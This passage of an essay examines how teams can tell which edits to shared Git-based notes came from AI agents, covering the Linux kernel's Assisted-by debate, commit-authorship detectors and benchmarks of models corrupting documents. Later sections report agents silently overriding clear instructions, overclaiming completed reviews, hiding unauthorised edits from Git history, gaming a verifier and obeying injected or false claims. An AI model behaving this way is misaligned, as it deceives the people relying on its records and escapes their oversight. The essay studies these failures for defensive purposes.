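Labels written in good faith can still be very inadequate, as a large mathematics project shows. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents translated a proof of about a hundred pages into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof supports a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. People set the goals, settled disagreements between the published proof and the code, and inspected the final definitions, but agents wrote all 126,367 lines.

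Only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) were marked as an agent's, because agents worked under the logins and Git settings of the people who ran them, and Git recorded those people as the authors. Agents wrote all the code, and if they also made nearly all the commits, the labels missed about seven in ten. An estimate of the agents' share based on the author fields would then have been too low by a factor of up to 3.5.

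Nobody in this project had a motive to hide the agents, since the paper is about what they can do and Lu and colleagues published the development history as part of their evidence. A reader can correct the authorship recorded in that history because the paper states that the agents wrote the code. In a shared knowledge base with the same settings but a real mixture of writers, a general statement like this would not identify who made each edit. The team would need another way to tell the edits apart, such as a program that guesses from an edit's style.

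### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by rule

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried to get labels by asking for them. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a meeting of senior developers in 2025 and reports that the written version came out with Linux 7.0. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to add a trailer in this form:

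```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The optional tools at the end are specialised programs for analysing code. Agents must not add a `Signed-off-by` trailer, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the work under the project's licence, because only a person can legally certify this. The person who submits the patch (a proposed change) must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Of the five parties, the rule covers the agent program, the model and the person who answers for the result.

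On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the trailer to `Assisted-by: LLM`, which would leave out the model's name. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, objected that the Git history had become free advertising for AI companies and asked what anyone gained from knowing the model. Brauner would have preferred no disclosure rule at all, since most people outside the core group ignored it. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied that naming models would help the project find commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet didn't know whether either use would ever prove helpful. Only 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5%, had the trailer. Corbet wanted the project to enforce the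 rule or drop it, because a rule "that everybody ignores is less than useful."

Corbet's two reasons also hold for a knowledge base. If a team learns that a model tends to alter numbers when it reformats tables, it will want a list of every page that model has edited. The team can't make that list if the edits are labeled only "LLM". The complaint about advertising hardly matters for private notes.

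The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the requirement. Layton's objections, quoted with the answers in a reply by Stoakes (2026), were much like Brauner's: not everybody complied, the tag advertised companies, and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended the requirement. Kroah-Hartman didn't care about the model's name but wanted to know when an LLM had been used, in order to review the patch accordingly, and already found the tag useful on many patches. Contributors who lied about it would be responsible for the lie.

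Other developers cared more about what the model had done. Pinchart (2026) quotes a suggestion to add comments to the trailers, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Pinchart wanted contributors to disclose AI use, but outside the Git history. Pinchart's example was Kubernetes, a large project for managing software on servers, which requires disclosure but forbids AI trailers. Later in July, Corbet prepared Brauner's short version but hesitated to apply it without a consensus. At least one maintainer was already removing the tags from patches before accepting them.

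After a summer of arguments, maintainers agreed on 8 October at the kernel's annual Maintainers Summit to drop the tag requirement, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Sasha Levin posted a patch to remove it the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had come to support the removal and that, as of 16 October, the patch had strong support but was not yet part of the kernel. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and suggested that they explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The cover letter doesn't go into the Git history.

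Low compliance was the main reason. In the Linux 7.3 cycle, 1,884 of 18,533 commits had the tag, or about 10%. Everyone agreed that far more had involved AI, but nobody knew how many. If half had, about 44% of the untagged commits would also have been AI-assisted, and a reviewer could conclude almost nothing from a missing tag. Some contributors hadn't read the rule, while others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Linux Stans also reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, worried that a mandatory tag would scare people away from the tools. Torvalds wants contributors to understand what they submit, whichever tools they use.

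LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that if serious defects turn up later, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code introduced them. That is true of the Git history, but nobody could tell reliably before either, because only a tenth of the commits had tags.

Losing the label would matter less for the kernel than for most teams with shared notes, because each kernel patch has a person who signs off on it and a maintainer who decides whether to accept it. A wiki where agents commit directly may have no such person, and the label may be the only sign that nobody has read the text. The kernel depends on contributors' honesty because it receives patches by email from thousands of people whose computers it doesn't control. A small team that runs its own agents can instead give each one a separate login and Git identity, have the software add a trailer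 naming the model and the requester, and reject agent commits that lack the trailer. It should do this before relying on anybody's memory or goodwill.

### Commit messages and transcripts as reasons

Once the team knows that an agent changed the count, it can look for the reason in the commit message, but that is only the writer's own account. "Improve formatting" fairly described nearly all of those 180 lines, while "Fix typo" was a lie. The message and the change may also have different writers. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers have secured a budget for using language models to create and edit commit messages as well as to review patches.

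A good commit message gives a reason that somebody can check. "Corrected the count to 2 after recount, see sheet 7" can be false, but a colleague can check it by opening sheet 7. It also helps to describe how the work was done. When Torvalds posted patches made with Claude Code that same October, Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relayed the explanation that the assistant had written the implementation, tests and first documentation, while Torvalds ran the benchmarks. A reviewer learns much more from this than from `Assisted-by: LLM`.

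A transcript of the agent's session is stronger evidence, provided that the agent program records it automatically and the agent can't edit it. It contains the colleague's request, word for word, and the agent's tool calls. If the request was "tidy this page", the colleague didn't ask for a new failure count. If the agent never opened the lab sheet before replacing the 4 with a 2, it had no evidence for the change, whatever it wrote in the commit message. The request and tool calls are records of events, but the agent's remarks about its motives are only its own account, as the commit message is.

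*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) describes Rekal, a tool that stores agent sessions in the repository. After each commit, Rekal saves the conversation, removes passwords and other secrets, and links the session to the commit's ID. It also marks where a person interrupted to correct the agent. In Guo's example, an engineer tells an agent not to retry failed messages at fixed intervals, because the retries would overwhelm the receiving system as it recovers. The agent changes the method, and anyone who wonders about the change days later can find the engineer's objection, even though nobody wrote any documentation.

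Guo tested how well the stored sessions could be used to answer real questions from developers. One of the two main test collections resembles a shared knowledge base, with about 4,000 Markdown documents and 1,400 recorded sessions. A separate model judged whether the retrieved material was sufficient (1 point), partly sufficient (half a point) or insufficient (0) to answer each question. The best method, which combined passages about a decision from many sessions, averaged 0.47 on the documents and 0.83 on a software system. On questions about why the team had done something, it scored only 0.33 and 0.50, respectively.

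These numbers are rough. Guo, who develops Rekal, used 15 questions per collection and a single judge, and warns that most differences between methods are within the margin of error. The failures are more informative. Apart from questions that the system had sent to the wrong method, every failure occurred because the answer had never been put into words in any session. Guo concludes that capture is now the main constraint, ahead of search. Better search can't recover a reason that the agent never stated, and more reasons will be lost if models come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

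Requests and tool calls are the most important part of a transcript to keep because they don't depend on how much the model explains. Reviewers may still be unable to access them. Cursor's format stores a link to the conversation, and if the link leads to a vendor's server, the evidence may be lost when the subscription ends. In Git AI's service for companies, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. This protects colleagues' privacy, but a reviewer has to ask that person what they requested. A workable compromise is to store the request, the list of files the agent opened and the edits it made where the whole team can read them, and to keep the rest of the conversation private unless a dispute arises.

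## Identifying agent edits that carry no label

Suppose the commit that changed "4 of 20" to "2 of 20" has a colleague's name but no trailer, and nobody kept a record of the session. The team can then examine only the changed lines and the commit message. Agents on average write differently from people, so a program trained on many examples of both might be able to identify which made the edit. Researchers have tried this on millions of software commits and on Wikipedia text.

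### A test on 7.8 million commits

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public software projects on GitHub. They identified agents' commits by their labels, which were the accounts that GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules use and the trailer that Claude Code adds. They then removed the labels, along with links and templates that would reveal the agent, and trained detectors to separate the agents' commits from the rest. They tested each detector only on projects absent from its training data. The main test covered about 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026, 5.9% of them from agents.

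The best detector weighed the words in each commit's message and changed lines and gave the commit a score. Three measures describe how well it did:

- AUC measures ranking. If someone picks one agent commit and one human commit at random, it is the chance that the agent's commit has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The detector reached 0.859.
- Precision is the share of flagged commits that really are an agent's. It depends on the score above which the detector flags a commit, which the researchers fixed before the test. Precision was 0.332.
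- Recall is the share of all agent commits that the detector flags. It was 0.497, so the detector missed about half of them.

Of every 1,000 flagged commits, about 332 had carried an agent's label and 668 had not. Precision can be this low despite a high AUC when the base rate, the share of all commits that are an agent's, is low. Precision and recall imply that the detector flagged only about 6.3% of the commits without a label. But those commits outnumbered the agents' by 16 to 1, so even this small error rate produced twice as many wrong flags as right ones.

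If recall and the error rate stayed the same, the detector would give these results on 10,000 commits at other base rates:

| Agents' share of commits | Agent commits flagged | Other commits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% (as in the test) | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 20% | 994 | 502 | 66% |
| 50% | 2,485 | 314 | 89% |

Horikawa and colleagues trained one detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. Its precision on Claude Code's commits rose from 0.028 to 0.320 as that agent's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, although its ranking of commits didn't improve. A knowledge base in which agents make half the edits would therefore get much more reliable flags than these software projects did, but the detector would still miss half of the agents' edits.

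Some of the 668 commits may be unlabelled agent work, because "human" in this test means only that the researchers found no label and no sign of an ordinary bot. The true precision may therefore be higher than 0.332. But people who hide their use of an agent may also rewrite its messages, which would make their commits harder to detect than ones whose labels a researcher removed. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know which way the errors in their labels bias the results.

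### Mostly a measure of long messages

Nearly all of the signal is in the commit message. The word-based detector did just as well with the message alone (0.859), but reached only 0.716 with the changed lines alone. In the typical project, Claude Code's median message has 73 words, compared with 10 for people. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached an AUC of 0.789. Another that used 32 measurements, including several of coding style, reached 0.792.

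To test detection without length as a cue, the researchers paired agent and human commits from the same project, month and programming language, with messages and changes of similar size. For Claude Code, the word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. With only the changed lines as input, the AUC was 0.533, hardly better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a strong general-purpose model, did no better than the simpler detectors. Given 16 labelled examples, it reached 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits.

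These detectors are weakest on commits like the team's example. Its message, "Improve formatting", is only two words long, so a detector trained to rely on long messages would probably give the commit a low score.

### New agents and later months

A detector is also of limited use for agents absent from its training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of training, the word-based detector's AUC for it was 0.524. The detector with 32 measurements had an AUC of 0.702, but at the cut-off chosen for the other agents, it detected only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Results for Copilot were similarly poor. Cursor, Devin and Google Jules were easier to recognise when left out, with AUCs of about 0.9, though there were few commits to test.

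Detector performance also changes over time. For a detector trained on commits from June 2025, the AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch. In February 2026, 26.3% of its commit messages contained the line "Initial plan"; by April only 8.8% did, and the share later recovered. Anyone using the detector to estimate Copilot's contribution could have mistaken the dip for a fall in its use. Retraining on newer commits helped with Claude Code but not clearly with Copilot. People's commit messages have also been getting longer, which may shrink the difference the detectors depend on.

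### Why AgenTag's results look better

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), published two months earlier, reports much better figures for a similar task. Ghaleb classified pull requests, which are proposed changes that bundle one or more commits with a title and a description. Five agents produced 33,580 of them, and people produced 6,618. With the labels removed, Ghaleb's system told agent pull requests from human ones with an F1 of 0.89, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.

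Much of the difference comes from the balance of the samples. Ghaleb used equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. On their own balanced sample, Horikawa and colleagues' highest-scoring detector had an F1 of 0.780, close to the 0.769 that Ghaleb got from commit messages alone. But its precision fell to 0.169 when they adjusted for the real share of agent commits.

Pull requests also contain more text than single commits. Ghaleb reached 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.89 after adding commit messages and other features. Many single commits have no such description, and neither do most edits in a wiki where agents commit directly.

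The two tests also divide their data differently. In Ghaleb's main test, pull requests from one project could appear in both training and testing, so a detector could learn a project's habits as well as an agent's. When training and testing used separate projects, all of which had both kinds of author, a detector using the title and description scored 0.81 instead of 0.85. The researchers also disagree about what counts as a label. Ghaleb treats Copilot's "Initial plan" as a habit that a detector can fairly use, but Horikawa and colleagues removed it from their word-based detector as a leftover signature. When they kept such lines and the co-author trailers, the AUC for Copilot on the size-matched pairs rose from 0.737 to 0.907.

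Ghaleb's AUC of 0.84 for unseen agents measures how well a program can tell a new agent's pull requests from those of agents it already covers, so it doesn't contradict the poor results for telling an unseen agent's pull requests from people's.

When agent commits are rare, a weighted F1 averaged over both classes can be high even if a detector finds none of them. The best detector in the test on 2.7 million commits had a weighted F1 of 0.919, but a program that labeled every commit as human would get about 0.912.

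Both studies found that code alone is a weak signal of which agent made an edit. Ghaleb got an F1 of 0.65 using only the code, and the four ways of representing code in the other study all did badly at telling agents apart. Human programmers, by contrast, are usually easiest to identify by their coding style.

### Detecting machine-written prose

The changed lines in a knowledge base are prose, which leaves a writer more choices than code does, so they might reveal more about the author. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors can tell human from machine-written text on Wikipedia. It compared passages written before ChatGPT existed with the output of four language models given the same tasks: opening a new section, summarising an article, or rewriting a biased passage in neutral language. Half of the texts in each test were human, so guessing would be right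 50% of the time. Detectors trained on similar examples averaged 78% accuracy, and those without such training averaged 58%.

The neutral rewrite is the closest of these to an agent tidying a page, because it keeps most of the original words. Trained detectors got only 61–65% right on single sentences but averaged 77% on whole English paragraphs, so the amount of text matters.

*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a larger test by the same group, shows why advertised accuracy can mislead. Four ready-made detectors were right more than 93% of the time when a model had written a whole article from a one-line request, but only 47% to 73% of the time on specific editing tasks. Trained detectors again did best on summaries, at about 90%, and worst on single sentences, at about 65%. A detector trained on one task often did little better than guessing on another. Flags would be even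 less reliable where machine text is rare. If a detector were right about 65% of both human and machine sentences, and 5.9% of sentences came from a machine, only about one flag in ten would be correct. The test used text from older models such as GPT-4o, so these percentages may not hold for current agents.

*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that marks the individual words a model has edited, without seeing the original text. It was trained on pairs of texts from before and after a model's edits, and reached an AUC of 0.885 at separating edited from unedited words. Light correction barely changed its scores, and it cannot mark deleted words. Git already shows which words changed, so the team needs to know only who changed them, and an edit to a single digit has no style that would identify who made it.

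Detectors can also raise false alarms on the kind of text found in real notes. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, uses a commercial detector called Pangram. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram did very well on plain prose, flagging none of the student edits made between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT. But it gave false alarms on outlines and bibliographies, with their bullet points, headings and fragments. Many knowledge bases consist largely of such text. Wiki Education now extracts the plain sentences before running the detector. This helps with articles, but it would leave little to check on a page of test results.

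The results on code apply only partly to notes. Base rates, unfamiliar agents and changing habits will complicate identification in any collection of text, as they do in code. Commit messages should help with notes too, if agents write their own. A team that requires a fixed structure for messages, as *Lore* proposes, would probably lose much of that signal. Longer passages of new prose may be easier to attribute than code, but small corrections to existing notes are not.

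### Ordering a review queue

These scores are still useful for deciding which commits to review first. Horikawa and colleagues found that agents made 31.6% of the 1% of commits scored highest by the detector with 32 measurements, compared with the 5.9% expected in a random selection. But that top 1% contained only about one in twenty of all agent commits.

High scores can also point to missing labels. In Ghaleb's data, 5.0% of the supposedly human pull requests mentioned an AI tool in their text. The share rose to 39.1% among those that the detector gave a probability above 0.9 of being an agent's, although the detector never had access to the mentions. Ghaleb says the ability to spot unknown agents "supports triage rather than adjudication", and the same is true of finding missing labels.

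Wiki Education staff remove text flagged by the AI detector Pangram from live articles and ask the contributor to quote the source passage behind each claim (Wiki Education, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026). If the contributor can do so, the text may return, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Pangram had flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles, and more than two-thirds of those contained claims that the cited sources didn't support. Wiki Education gives no comparable figure for the articles Pangram didn't flag, and says it has no good way of telling how much machine-written text goes undetected.

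A team should not sort the whole queue this way, though, because the detectors rank edits by how much they resemble an agent's. Wikipedia's vandalism classifiers instead estimate how likely an edit is to do damage. The commit with the wrong failure count would come near the bottom of a list that puts long messages first.

A detector's score also cannot assign responsibility. With the precision found in the large test, the team might be wrong two times in three if it blamed an agent for every flagged commit. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that some people write like a language model, and that "more evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs is needed to justify sanctions". Even a perfect detector would show only that an agent made the edit, not who asked for it or approved it.

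## What a silent rewrite is and how often models make them

The team cannot judge whether an edit did harm just by knowing that an agent made it. The tidy-up did harm because it met the three conditions of a silent rewrite: it changed the meaning of an existing record, nobody had asked for the change, and the team got no notice of it.

An edit is announced if the commit message or the page states what changed, so that a reader doesn't have to compare versions. A diff doesn't count as an announcement, because Git can show one for every committed change, and no committed edit would then be silent. "Corrected the count to 2 after recount" is an announcement. "Update results" is borderline, because it gives a reader a reason to look but doesn't specify what to look at.

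*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) offers a usable test for changes of meaning: whether the old text allows a situation that the new text rules out. If a note says a mineral holds "roughly 1.5 percent water" and an editor changes "roughly" to "exactly", a true value of 1.49% fits the old wording but not the new. The reader doesn't need to know the true value to see that the claim has changed. For a knowledge base, the test should run in both directions, because an edit can also weaken a claim. Changing "4 of 20 samples failed" to "some samples failed", for example, allows a count of 2, which the old text ruled out.

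Several ordinary kinds of edit come close to a silent rewrite:

| Kind of edit | What happens to "4 of 20 samples failed" | How it differs from a silent rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate update | Becomes "5 of 20" after a retest, and the message says so | Somebody announced the change |
| Paraphrase | Becomes "4 of the 20 samples did not pass" | The meaning is the same |
| Lossy summary | Becomes "some samples failed" in a summary that a colleague requested | The colleague asked for less detail |
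| Open deletion | Disappears, and the message says why | Somebody announced the change |
| Deliberate concealment | Becomes "2 of 20", and the writer takes steps to hide it | It is a silent rewrite with an intention behind it |

A silent rewrite needs no bad intention, so a reviewer can identify one without guessing at an agent's motives.

### Hard cases

Suppose a page quotes a supplier's email, "2 of 20 samples failed", but the lab sheet records 4. If an agent changes the 2 to a 4 inside the quotation marks, the number is correct but the page now misquotes the supplier. This is a silent rewrite unless the agent discloses the change. The better edit leaves the quotation alone and adds the lab's figure after it.

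Merging two conflicting notes is a harder case because somebody asked for the merge. If one note gives a count of 4 and the other gives 2, the agent has to handle the conflict, but the request doesn't specify which count to keep. The agent can preserve both records by giving both counts with their sources. If it keeps only the 2 without telling anyone, it has silently rewritten the other note, even if 2 is correct, because the request covers only the changes that the merge requires.

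Whether an edit is a silent rewrite depends on the kind of page. Suppose a team chooses supplier A on price in March and switches to supplier B in June. Replacing A with B on the page "Current suppliers" is a routine update. Making the same replacement in the decision log's March entry would falsely record that the team chose B in March. Agents are likely to make this mistake when a colleague asks them to "update the supplier everywhere", and the colleague may not have thought of the log either. Adding a new entry for June avoids the problem.

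An agent may also edit the record of its own mistake. Suppose its log reads "deleted three lab sheets by accident, recovered two", and it later shortens this to "recovered lab sheets from backup". The new entry is true, but its meaning has changed because it no longer shows that one sheet was lost. A colleague might accept this as a loose summary on another page, but here the agent is editing a record of its own conduct. A team would do well to let agents add to such entries but never edit them.

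In the last case, text is lost without a model changing a sentence. *RevGuard* (2026), a design for safer document editing, describes an agent that has to change a paper's title. After the agent reads the file but before it saves, a co-author rewrites a section. The agent then saves the full text it had read earlier with the new title, overwriting the co-author's work. The agent did what it was told and the result looks fine, yet all three conditions hold. Git's merge check would catch this if the agent and co-author worked on separate branches, but not if they shared a folder.

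### Twenty edits in a row

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated editing by a model. Its test, DELEGATE-52, was published in April and has 310 work environments from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), 5 to 10 editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need.

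Grading an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with. The researchers avoided needing one by making every task reversible. In one task, the model must split a charity's ledger into a file for each expense category and then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. The model does each step in a fresh session so that it can't remember the original, and ten round trips make 20 interactions.

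A program written for each field then compares the meaning of the result with that of the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g does not change the score, but writing 800 g lowers it sharply.

The researchers tested 19 models. These are the results for five of them, with 100 as a perfect score:

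| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 68.8% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models, the frontier models of the time, lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The scoring programs weight some parts of a document more than others, and one wrong number can lower the score a lot, so the points lost don't equal the share of facts that became wrong.

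A large failure in the table is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip, and such drops caused about 80% of the documents' total loss. Many runs of the best models had none. A wiki page may therefore come through several edits nearly intact and then lose a great deal in the next one, so a good record is weak evidence about the next edit. An error like the changed failure count is much harder to notice than a ruined page. One wrong number on a long page might lower the score by a point or less, which puts it in the remaining fifth of the loss.

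Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from corruption by counting elements, such as the entries in a ledger. If 18 of 20 entries survive and the score is 70, then 10 of the 30 lost points come from missing entries and 20 from wrong ones. Deletion explained 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Reviewers can easily spot a page that has shrunk, but better models leave pages of the right length with wrong contents, which are harder to catch.

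Scores were lower for longer documents, and the gap grew with each edit. In a separate test on five fields, GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Leaving out the irrelevant files raised its final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. It finished about 20 points higher when it repeated a single task ten times instead of rotating through several. Extending the test to 100 interactions lowered its score to 58.7, with no sign of levelling off.

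Python code was nearly unharmed, and it was the only field in which most models, 17 of the 19, still scored at least 98 at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that high in 11 of the 52 fields. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 preserved documents with a repetitive structure modestly better than natural prose. Most knowledge bases contain much prose, so results from programming are a poor guide to how well agents will preserve them.

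The test covers two of the three conditions for a silent rewrite: the contents changed, and nobody had asked for the change. The score depends only on the files, so it can't show whether a model ever mentioned a problem. It also can't show which half of a round trip went wrong.

A rough estimate is possible for the wikis that Karpathy describes, where a batch of fifty sources may cause 500 page edits. In the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and about 14% of the other two frontier models' runs had a large failure. If 500 wiki edits went as badly as 250 such round trips, the batch would contain 16 to 35 large failures. That is probably too high, because adding a paragraph to a page is easier than reorganising a ledger. A tenth of that number would still mean two or three badly damaged pages per batch.

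### Whole files or targeted edits

The main objection to these numbers is that the models had no tools in the main test. They had to write out every changed file in full, so each word was another chance to make a mistake. Coding agents usually specify only a passage and its replacement, and ordinary software makes the substitution, which leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

Laban and colleagues ran four GPT models with tools, and the models scored about 6 points lower on average than they did without them. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. But the harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools, was simple. It let the models read, write and delete whole files and run Python scripts, but it had no command for replacing a passage. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the user simonw called this "just round-tripping with an extra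 step" and expected a better harness to give better results. Another user argued that a person who had to retype an entire document to make one change would do even worse.

The objection is right for small corrections. An agent that fixes a date with a replace command can't alter a failure count twenty lines below, so the 25-point figure has little bearing on such edits. The objection is weaker for reorganisation, such as the tidy-up in the example. The models could have made replacements with a Python script, yet GPT 5.4 wrote the files by hand in about half of its tasks. Splitting a page, merging pages or turning paragraphs into lists also changes nearly every line, so a replace command saves little work. Splitting and merging were among the operations GPT 5.2 handled worst.

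A script can also change far more than the user requested. A third user in the Hacker News thread described a recent case in which somebody had a model update the comment at the top of each source file. The model wrote a tool for the job, and the tool also changed every line ending in those files, though this didn't affect their meaning.

Microsoft, where the three researchers work, responded to the attention in May 2026 with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. *Further Notes* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool that does not measure overall ability or user satisfaction. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions and at under 1% for Python. It adds that the harness does not represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with "verification loops, orchestration, and domain-specific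 tooling".

That is plausible, but Microsoft gives no figures for it, and verification can make results worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested an add-on called Jev that makes certain decisions for an agent, including whether a result is good enough to accept. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, this check raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered it for the other five models. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one of that model's tasks, the correct output had some blank cells. Jev rejected it, and the model filled the blanks with the word "Keep". An agent that "lints" a wiki for gaps could similarly fill in a field that a colleague left empty on purpose.

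The published DELEGATE-52 scores stop at models from March 2026. Newer models very likely do better, since the score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, a model 16 months newer, but how much loss remains in the models of December 2026 is unknown. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) provides the nearest later evidence, though on a different task. It had models build a user interface and then revise it, with five requests in a row. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, passed 74.9% of the individual requests but got through all five in only 37.3% of cases. In August 2026, success on single edits still overstated how reliable models were over a sequence.

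### A model that discards its own notes

Some agents keep notes for themselves and rewrite them after every task, much as an agent maintains a wiki. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure of this method on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday applications such as email. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them into 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes.

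The researchers call this context collapse. They report one case from one memory system and give no rate, but they consider it a risk wherever a model rewrites its accumulated notes in full. The model threw away nearly everything, although the instruction to rewrite did not ask it to. Git would make such a collapse easy to see and undo, as long as somebody looked at the size of the diff before the agent used the shortened notes.

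Their remedy is to keep the notes as separate items, each with its own identifier. The model proposes a few new or changed items, and ordinary software merges them into the collection, so items the model doesn't mention stay unchanged. A team can organise a wiki of test results the same way, with one entry per test. However, the way the system limits growth needs caution. It removes items whose meanings a program scores as nearly the same, and "4 of 20 samples failed" might look like a duplicate of "2 of 20 samples failed".

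### Why models change what they should keep

The evidence is strongest for copying errors, since DELEGATE-52 gave the models no reason to alter anything. Rewording adds to the risk. In Kaliutau's experiment, the open model Gemma 4 31B was told to reword passages while keeping every claim and qualification. A review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible unplanned shift in meaning in 20. Rewording also made it harder to detect changes that the experimenter had planted. Four models acting as judges wrongly approved the same altered sentence 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the text around it had also been reworded. A commit that reformats 180 lines can hide an altered sentence in the same way.

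Compression explains context collapse and probably some of the deletions by weaker models. Compression should be most common where an agent has to keep a page short. The stale copy that *RevGuard* describes results from a fault in how software coordinates writers, so a better model wouldn't fix it.

A model may also replace its instructions with its own judgement. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 current models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often the models weakened or altered the instructions without disclosing it. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against 5.8% for the other 13 models together. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude drafts, the model admitted in about three-quarters of them that it had substituted its own judgement. These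 were new drafts, so no existing record changed, but the same behaviour would produce a silent rewrite if a team asked an agent to move agreed terms from a meeting note to a contract page.

Text that an agent reads while it works can also prompt it to make a change. An attacker may hide instructions in a document that the agent later takes into the wiki, and En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) discloses vulnerabilities under the title "AI Worming through Word". A false complaint can be enough, even without hidden instructions. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent starts from verifiably correct work, then reads a false claim that this work caused some problem. The claim appears in a message, a file or the project's standing instructions. The agent has evidence that the work is correct but can't reach the facts that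 would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask.

Many agents damaged correct work. The worst of the 14 models, MiniMax-M2.7, did so in 60.06% of its runs. Stronger models often found the supporting evidence and did the damage anyway. In one task, an agent recognised that deleting a certificate setting would cut off a website's secure connections, but still deleted it. Accusations in the project's own files were among the most dangerous, which matters for a wiki that agents consult before they edit. A comment saying "these failure counts are too high" might be enough to make an agent change correct counts. Such a comment does invite some kind of correction, so not every resulting edit is strictly a silent rewrite. Mao and colleagues also found that agents damaged work they had just finished more often than inherited work with saved evidence, which supports keeping the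 link to the lab sheet beside the count.

There is only indirect evidence that agents rewrite records to make themselves look better. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had six models review collections of files in 1,200 runs and compared what they read with what they said they had reviewed. Telling the models to share the work with other agents increased the amount read, but their reports of incomplete reviews still tended to be misleading. The models made their own work look better in these reports, but they did not change any older record. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that kept unauthorised edits out of the Git history comes closer to showing a motive, but it hid edits rather than falsifying a note. Neither case shows how often an agent would rewrite a record of its own failures to look better.

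A diff shows the changed digit but not its cause, which a log of the agent's tool calls can narrow down. If the agent wrote out the whole page again, the most likely explanation is a copying error. If it replaced only that line, it meant to change the count, and the team should look at what it had read just before.

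## Methods for detecting changed meaning

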